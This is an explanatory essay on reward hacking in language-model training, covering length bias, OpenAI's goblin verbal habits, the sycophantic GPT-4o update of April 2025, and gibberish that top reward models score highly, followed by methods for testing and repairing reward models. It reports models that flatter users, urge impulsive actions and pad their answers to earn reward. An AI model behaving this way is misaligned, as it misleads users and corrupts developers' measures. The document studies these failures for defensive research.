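Length is the best-documented spurious feature. Singhal and colleagues studied it using 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are small by current standards, and three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply.

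| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward, among answers to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after reinforcement learning, in tokens (word fragments) | 100, then 230 | 203, then 257 | 59, then 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

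The researchers calculated the last row by sorting answers into bands of 20 tokens and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already close to the length limit.

The imbalance in the data was small. If length were the only input, a 55.7% win rate for longer answers would justify a bonus of 0.23. Yet the reward model trained on WebGPT, which had the weakest imbalance, followed length most closely, which fits the suspicion about a few easy examples. That model predicted 61.5% of the raters' choices, about six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

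Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%.

A length bias in the judges may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. When Singhal and colleagues took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, these answers were longer than the length-trained policy's on WebGPT and RLCD, yet they won only 48% and 52% of the time. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged empty repetition and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful, which makes it harder to say how much of the 2023 progress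 was reward hacking.

Developers have since tried to remove the bias toward longer answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model picked the correct answer over a wrong one far more often when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer, top-ranked models picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Length still affected their scores when correctness stayed the same, but longer answers now scored lower.

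Answers can also grow longer when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one, instead of being learned from comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which this happened. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them.

### The same error without reinforcement learning

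The pneumonia program that learned to recognise hospitals made the same mistake as a reward model that scores length, although it had no policy or reward. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

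Accuracy here is the chance that a program ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH scans by hospital alone scored 0.861. A neural network trained on scans from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new scans from them. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone, because knowing the hospital no longer helped. On scans from Indiana, it scored 0.815.

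Hospitals differ in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled version. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. Only the split between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate in training | New scans from the same hospitals | Scans from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

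Making the hospital a better predictor of pneumonia raised the model's score by 0.16 on hospitals in its training data and lowered it by about 0.09 elsewhere. The direction is clear, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its scans showed pneumonia.

Removing the clue would have been difficult. A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. The metal tokens helped, but in a sample of NIH scans, most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The same difficulty arises with reward models for text, because length, layout and tone are present throughout an answer.

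Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise its score, so the policy produces more of whatever features the reward model has learned to reward. The hospital study had no such step, because nobody was altering scans to raise their scores.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how a spurious feature favored by a reward ended up in a product. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed it using "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

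The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis showed that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy came with instructions to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

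The instructions explained some of the whimsy. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

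That percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't show how large the bonus was. Because the comparison was between outputs for the same task, the result can't be explained by some tasks tending to produce both goblins and high scores. But the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the signal was supposed to reward. OpenAI did not explain why the signal favoured creatures. The simplest explanation is that creature metaphors appeared alongside the style the designers wanted and earned part of the reward meant for it.

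OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. The company describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the verbal tic, and the model then produces the tic more often. Developers reuse some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, so the next round of training starts from a model already more inclined to mention goblins.

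A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI has not separated the effect of reused outputs from the effect of the habit generalising within the model.

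As a stopgap, the company instructed Codex never to mention such creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to find with a word search. A habit of slightly overstating the evidence could spread the same way, but a word search would not find it.

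### What raters like and designers do not want

Flattery differs from length in the example because raters do choose it. In this field, sycophancy means the tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Fitting the reward model more accurately to raters' choices doesn't fix this, because agreement is part of what they are choosing.

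Shapira and colleagues work out when a reward model learns raters' preference for agreement. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair an answer that agrees with the belief with one that corrects it. They compute the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in each pair, then average these across pairs. If the average is positive and the pairwise formula describes the raters well, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher mean reward than correcting ones.

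Raters can favour the agreeing answer in most pairs while correction still earns the higher mean reward, because a few firm rejections of a false answer can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer has a 55% chance of winning in each of nine pairs and a 5% chance in a tenth. Its log-odds are about 0.2 in each of the nine pairs and −2.9 in the tenth. These average to −0.11, so correction earns the higher mean reward.

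The researchers then measured how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or wrongly challenged a right one, they generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers amplified the reward model's existing preference. It made agreement more common on those prompts, increasingly so as the number of samples grew, and less common on the rest.

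Fein and colleagues tested each reward model for sycophancy using only questions it got right when the user expressed no opinion. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. One of the newer models reached 58%.

All five models also gave higher scores to wrong answers stated flatly than to the same answers introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer included this hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. These tests covered only reward models, so they do not show whether human raters' preference for confident answers was the cause.

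Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings this way.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update's training included a reward based on those buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

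OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that flattery scores −1 on the main signal and +2 on user feedback. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, flattery's overall score is −0.4. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the overall score rises to +0.2, even though flattery still scores the same on each signal. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of user feedback, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

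Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave positive results. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial could not have settled the question, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. The trial therefore shared the reward's bias. The testers who thought the model felt off had more independent evidence, though they had no numbers to compare with the trial's.

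### Answers unlike any that raters compared

Raters almost always compare two readable answers, so training fits the reward model's scores to their choices on readable text but does little to constrain its scores for other text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for nonsense that reward models score highly. Their main target was a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for such models. They tested two versions of the search, each on 100 prompts with eight responses per prompt.

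| Text | Average score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.48 | – |
| Random strings | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish from the first search | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from the second search | +43.78 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A response made of repeated programming terms and scraps of several languages scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. If the pairwise formula held for such text, the gibberish's 26.3-point lead in average score would mean that raters prefer it by odds of more than 200 billion to one.

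Length alone does not explain these scores. In one of the searches, the researchers cut the responses to various lengths, and every version up to 1,792 tokens scored below the GPT-5 average. The score rose from about 7 to above 30 only when they restored the last 256 tokens. Strangeness doesn't explain the scores either. High-scoring nonsense is rare enough that it took an optimiser to find it, and random strings scored badly. The second search's outputs averaged −18.15 before the search began.

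Zhang and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model, so the weakness was not limited to one model. But they were trying to break the reward models and had switched off the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ordinary training keeps that penalty and begins with a policy that writes readable text. The experiment shows that a top-ranked reward model can contain enormous errors, but not how often ordinary training would reach them.

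## Testing a reward model for surface features, and repairing it

A developer can look for faults in a reward model before training a policy on it. The basic method is to change one thing about an answer, keep everything else the same, and see how much the score changes.

### Pairs that differ in one way

The first step is to list features that might earn undeserved reward. Some are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. For features that take judgement to spot, *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a prompt for rating answers on quality alone, with instructions not to raise the score just for emoji, headers, a confident tone, flattery or hedging.

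Checking whether these features correlate with high scores is not enough, because features tend to occur together. In the original human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was the better one 99.3% of the time, so a rater who cared only about length would have made almost the same choices as one who cared only about quality. The researchers had annotators judge pairs again with the lengths inverted, but still could not separate length bias from quality.

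*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore has a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of one feature, such as jargon, while its length stays roughly the same. A developer needs two sets of such pairs:

- **Style pairs** have the same content but differ in length, format or tone. The score should barely move.
- **Quality pairs** have the same length, format and tone, but one answer contains an error. The score should clearly fall.

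Someone should read a sample of both sets, because a model that rewrites an answer can also add or drop facts.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong sentence's score by 0.19, to 4.66.

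### A worked example

The scores below are invented. Each of four questions has a correct answer and a wrong one, and each answer has a short version and a longer version that adds no information.

| Question | Correct, short | Correct, padded | Wrong, short | Wrong, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

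Padding a correct answer raises its score by 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.9 points, or 1.0 on average. Making a short answer wrong lowers the score by 0.4, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5 points, or 0.6 on average.

This reward model can detect errors, since it scores the correct answer higher on every question when the lengths match. But a policy trained on it would usually gain more reward by padding an answer than by correcting it, and padding is easier, so the developer should not train on it yet.

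Four questions are too few to determine how large the two effects are, and a real test needs hundreds of pairs. Padding raised the score every time, which is fairly convincing, but on question 2 the error lowered the score more than the padding raised it.

It also needs some human judgements, because people may want part of the extra detail. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports two rates. The skew rate is how often the reward model favours the version with more of the feature, which is 100% for padding here. The miscalibration rate is how often the model's preference differs from that of the majority of people. If most people preferred the short version on three of the four questions, the miscalibration rate would be 75%.

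### Searching for features that nobody listed

A list of surface features includes only those its author thought of. To find others, the developer can sample many answers to each prompt and look for words, phrases or layouts that are more common among the highest-scoring ones. OpenAI's goblin audit was a search of this kind. High-scoring answers also have real strengths in common, so a feature found this way is only a possible problem until style pairs confirm it.

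*RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of this. It uses counterfactual pairs to filter candidate explanations of a reward model's scores, and it identified six possible reward-hacking mechanisms that are more specific than "length" or "confidence". The researchers then built training data to counter these mechanisms. Three reward models retrained on such data did better on two tests of bias and kept most of their general ability.

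### Why ordinary accuracy misses the fault

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning how often it scores the better answer higher. This accuracy can mislead, as the invented reward model shows. It scores the correct answer higher on all four questions when that answer is padded and the wrong one is short, but only on question 2 when the wrong answer is padded and the correct one is short.

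Suppose a reward model picks the better answer 100% of the time when it is the longer of the two and 25% of the time when it is the shorter. If the better answer is longer in 70% of held-out comparisons, the model's expected accuracy is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 25% = 77.5%. The same model's expected accuracy would be 92.5% if the better answer were longer in 90% of comparisons, and 62.5% if the split were even.

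Held-out comparisons from the same raters have the same imbalance in surface features as the training data, so relying on that imbalance raises the reward model's test score. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds such an imbalance in comparisons of clinical answers, where the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, even when the longer answers did not perform better on safety.

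Benchmarks can add their own imbalances. Liu and colleagues point out that many earlier benchmarks used a strong language model to write the better answers and a weak one to write the worse ones, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler clue in the mathematics questions of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. Every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

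### What RM-Bench and reWordBench measure

RM-Bench tests whether style can outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores. GPT-4o wrote most of both the right and wrong answers, so a reward model is less able to tell them apart by which model wrote them. For general chat, the researchers had errors inserted into correct answers and had people check the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled solutions until they had one right and one wrong.

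Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Comparing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the Normal comparisons, the styles match. In the Easy ones, the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard ones, the wrong answer does. The invented reward model above would score 100% on Easy and Normal but 25% on Hard.

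Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. These three show different patterns:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average but did worse than chance on Hard, where it was right on 28.4% of the mathematics questions. SOLAR had the best Hard score of the three but did worse on Easy than on Hard, so it seems to have the opposite bias, towards plain answers. The gap between Easy and Hard is therefore more informative than the Hard score alone.

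RM-Bench's concise and detailed answers differ in content as well as style. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones. In general chat, the concise versions average about 40 tokens and the detailed ones 350 or more, so the detailed answers also contain more information. The wrong answers are still wrong in both versions.

reWordBench measures something else, which is whether a reward model's ranking survives changes that should not affect it. Wu and colleagues took comparisons from RewardBench and applied 28 kinds of change. Some are mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others target one subject, such as renaming the variables in a program. The benchmark reports how far accuracy falls.

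All ten reward models the team tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below 50%. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate one lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so a developer who chose by the original ranking could easily have picked a worse model. Some changes did not affect the ranking but shifted the scores a lot, which could still make training unstable.

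Most of these changes apply to both answers, so a fixed bonus for one feature would cancel out. If the invented reward model added one point to every padded answer, padding both answers would leave its ranking unchanged, and reWordBench would not detect the bonus. RM-Bench's Hard comparisons would detect it, but RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown formatting, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

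### Repairs that add training pairs

One way to repair a reward model is to add examples that contradict the shortcut. Wu and colleagues paraphrased every answer in the training data and added a penalty to the fitting:

α × (score of the original − score of the paraphrase)²

A larger α penalizes the reward model more for scoring two wordings of the same answer differently. The penalty made the model more stable but less accurate on ordinary comparisons.

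*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents CROME, a method that trains a reward model to be sensitive to quality as well as insensitive to style. A large language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The better version becomes the winner of a new comparison, called a causal pair.

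The neutral pairs teach the model what to ignore. CROME takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, which makes both almost equally useless. It labels the pair a tie and adds this term to the fitting, where d is the difference between the two scores:

−½ [ln sigmoid(d) + ln sigmoid(−d)]

The term is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A one-point bonus for padding would raise it to 0.81, so training pushes the bonus down. Nobody has to identify padding in advance, because the reward model is trained to ignore any difference between two irrelevant answers. Versions of CROME with neutral pairs were more robust than a version with causal pairs alone. The method's main drawback is that it needs a capable language model to write the new pairs. It also did worse than an earlier repair, RRM, on some of RewardBench's harder chat questions.

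Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to find its own mistakes. Their method, REFORM, searches for good answers that the reward model scores low. At each step, a policy trained to give good answers proposes several likely next words, and the search picks one that lowers the score while keeping the text fluent. REFORM also searches for bad answers that score high, using a second policy trained on reversed preferences. It keeps only the examples that the reward model ranks on the wrong side of the original comparison, then retrains the model on them with the correct labels.

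This took little extra data. On one dataset, REFORM increased the comparisons from 42,537 to 46,790, while RRM used 340,296. The retrained models were generally more robust when the researchers padded answers or misspelled and repeated harmful words, but did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. The method assumes that the first policy's answers are good and the second's are bad. If either assumption is wrong, retraining teaches the reward model a new error.

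### Repairs that change how the score is built

The other approach leaves the comparisons alone and restricts what the reward model can do with them. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe each answer by a list of features θ₁, θ₂, …, none of which can be negative. Each feature has a weight Φ that is the same for all answers and cannot be negative either. The score is

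r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

The method is Bayesian, meaning that it treats the features and weights as uncertain and starts from an assumption about their likely values, here that most are close to zero. A feature therefore gains weight only if it explains enough of the raters' choices. In about a quarter of the test comparisons, near-zero weights suppressed features that would otherwise have favoured the wrong answer. The method needs little extra computation, but it gives developers one more setting to tune.

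Yang and colleagues split the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. The score depends only on the first part, which training compresses so that it keeps little beyond what predicts raters' choices. The second part is meant to hold everything else. A separate small network is trained to predict raters' choices from the second part, while the representation is adjusted to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original representation, so training cannot meet these goals by discarding information. The method adds three components to the usual reward model and several settings that balance them.

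Neither method includes an independent way to identify which predictive features are spurious. If length predicts raters' choices, Duan and colleagues' model can give it a weight, and the opposing network in Yang and colleagues' model would push it out of the second part. The case for these methods therefore depends on their test results.

The table compares each repair with a standard reward model trained on the original comparisons.

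| Repair | Measure | Standard | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase penalty | Accuracy on RewardBench's "Chat Hard" questions | 70.6% | 66.4% |
| | Accuracy after reWordBench's changes to them | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| CROME | Accuracy on RewardBench | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| | Accuracy on reWordBench, with a different model writing the pairs | 60.0% | 67.9% |
| REFORM | Ordinary accuracy, Anthropic dataset | 63.3% | 62.7% |
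| | Ordinary accuracy, PKU dataset | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Bayesian non-negative | Accuracy on RM-Bench | 57.3% | 60.4% |
| | Correlation between length and score on Hard answers | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Factored representation | Ordinary accuracy on dialogue | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| | Accuracy after training with a planted phrase | 59.2% | 70.6% |

REFORM's losses are small enough to be due to chance, since they amount to about three comparisons in one test and nine in the other, out of 512 in each.

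With the Bayesian method, the reward model's scores no longer followed length closely, but some other aspect of style probably still influenced them. Judging from the method's RM-Bench average, Hard accuracy rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, still well below the 50% expected by chance. Easy accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.9%, so the gap between the two widened.

The planted phrase gives the clearest evidence because Yang and colleagues knew it was spurious. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it equally often to both. Compared with training on clean data, the standard model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy and the factored model lost 1.7.

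### Some good answers have to be long

Removing a feature can also remove real quality. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studies how language models respond to a cue that the user prefers short answers. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical information it kept fell from 88% to 70%. The models cut optional information more heavily than decision-critical information, but most of the extra omissions came simply from writing less. A reward model that pushed a policy towards brevity could cause the same loss.

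Style pairs avoid this problem if both answers really have the same content, because then they penalise a bonus for padding, not for information. A third set of pairs can catch the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found in some newer reward models. Each pair has a short answer that leaves out something the user needs and a longer one that includes it, and the longer answer should score higher.

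Evidence that a reward model's scores no longer rise with length is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues grouped winning answers to mathematics problems by length and found that their model gave every group nearly the same average score. Those scores are right only if the longer answers were no better than the shorter ones.

### Features that the repair did not cover

A repair that targets a list of spurious features may leave others uncorrected. CROME and the two structural methods reduce this risk because they need no such list, though CROME depends on a language model's list of what counts as quality. REFORM needs neither list, but Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that it cannot find every failure. It also does not explain the examples it finds.

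Some evidence suggests that repairs carry over to changes the reward model wasn't trained on. Wu and colleagues trained their reward model only on paraphrases, then tested it on other changes, such as typing errors and added quotation marks. On the harder chat questions, those changes lowered the standard model's accuracy by 17.1 percentage points and the repaired model's by 8.9. Developers can run a similar test by leaving a few known features out of the repair and then testing the model on them.

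Even so, all these tests use changes that someone thought of. No one would have thought to test for the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. Testers therefore have to keep looking for other features after a repair, and look again once a policy starts producing new kinds of answers.

### Does a better reward model train a better policy?

Developers repair a reward model to get a better policy, but raising the reward model's benchmark score does not guarantee one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this discrepancy the "proxy gap". In one group of eight strong reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

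Yang and colleagues report a more extreme case. InfoRM, an earlier repair that also compresses the reward model's internal representation, picked the better mathematics answer 66.1% of the time, close to the standard reward model's 67.9%. Yet the policy trained on InfoRM solved 48.0% of the problems, while the one trained on the standard model solved 67.8%. The InfoRM policy's predicted reward and true accuracy diverged sharply during training.

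A reward model's benchmark accuracy may be a poor guide to how it will do in training, partly because benchmarks contain other models' answers, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). During training, the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts, which may look different from those in the benchmark.

Harder tests seem to predict policy performance somewhat better. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and policy performance, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But they used only four reward models, and the result could be chance (p = 0.07). *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy correlated at 0.37 with policy performance, while a score that also checked the reasoning correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and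 76%, and this narrow range may partly explain their weak correlation.

The evidence that the repairs improve policies varies in strength:

- **Paraphrase penalty and CROME.** Wu and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 64 answers, and also fine-tuned a policy on the picks. A language model acting as judge preferred the results from the repaired reward model in up to 59% of cases. For CROME, the evidence comes only from picking among sampled answers. With 32 to choose from, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick 44.8% of the time and the standard model's 21.9%, with the rest ties. Picking from a fixed model's answers puts less pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does, because the policy never adapts to its mistakes.
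- **REFORM.** Policies trained with reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation were about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful, as judged by Google's Gemini.
- **Bayesian non-negative model.** Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained policy to its starting model 51% of the time, with 18% ties. This shows that training helped, but not that the repair did. Across eight benchmarks, the average rose from 67.5% to 75.0% for one starting model and from 62.1% to 62.3% for another, going by the individual results, which do not match the starting averages printed in the paper. Two of the eight tests account for 94% of the larger gain.
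- **Factored representation.** The trained policy solved 74.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained on the standard reward model.

The last result is the strongest because it compares two trained policies and uses correct answers that were not part of the reward. A developer can run the same comparison on a small scale by training one policy on the original reward model and another on the repaired one, then scoring both with a gold reward.

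## Finding the point in training where the score and the goal part

Comparing two finished policies shows which is better, but not whether training should have stopped sooner. To find that out, a developer has to measure both the proxy and a gold reward throughout training and note when they stop rising together.

### When a change can raise the proxy and lower the goal

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* compares policies by their expected return, the total reward they earn on average. It uses two reward functions, a proxy and a true reward that represents the intended goal. The proxy is hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the expected proxy return but lower the expected true return.

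The paper's example is a robot that cleans a three-room house. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |

A robot that goes from doing nothing to cleaning the attic improves on both the proxy and the true reward. But a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic gains a point on the proxy and loses one on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable.

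If the proxy also rewards the bedroom, no switch from one fixed set of rooms to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. But the robot can also act at random. If it cleans the bedroom and kitchen on a random 90% of days and nothing on the others, it averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. Switching to cleaning only the attic every day raises the proxy reward to 1 and lowers the true reward to 1.

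The paper's main theorem applies to the set of all policies, including random ones, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If two reward functions are unhackable on that set, then either they rank all the policies in the same order or at least one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. A trivial proxy is unhackable only because no policy can raise it, so it is useless for training. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered, but it does not hold for a finite list of policies. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable even though it does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

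Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if a harmful switch between policies exists, even if training is unlikely to produce it. A proxy for washing dishes would count as hackable because some policy might neglect the dishes and solve climate change, although a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find that policy. The paper calls the definition "arguably too strict". Since nearly every useful proxy is hackable in this sense, the label does not help a developer decide when to stop training.

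### Comparing the result with the starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) say that people choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking something that goes along with the goal there. Their definition of reward hacking therefore requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

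One of their tests is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate in ordinary driving. After training on average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which let the highway traffic move freely and stopped the cars on the ramps. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

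This definition suits practice better because it compares the trained policy with one the developer already has and could keep using. It also excludes scores that never tracked the goal, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The developer can estimate the correlation before training by scoring a sample of the base policy's outputs with a gold measure. The proxy may still be badly wrong about behaviour the base policy never shows. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls this the less strict of the two definitions.

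But the starting policy is a low standard for comparison. If training raises the true reward by ten points and then lowers it by six, the developer would have done better to stop at the peak. This is over-optimisation, but it is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the final policy still beats the starting one.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by how much the policy's outputs have changed. For a single prompt, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy π from the starting policy π₀ is

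KL = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability.

The model in the earlier example starts out writing long answers half the time. If we count only whether an answer is long, training that raises the share to 70% gives a KL divergence of 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. Raising the share to 98.6% gives about 0.62.

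Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, changes the outputs without training the policy. Its KL divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore measures distance as d, the square root of KL.

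### Over-optimisation curves

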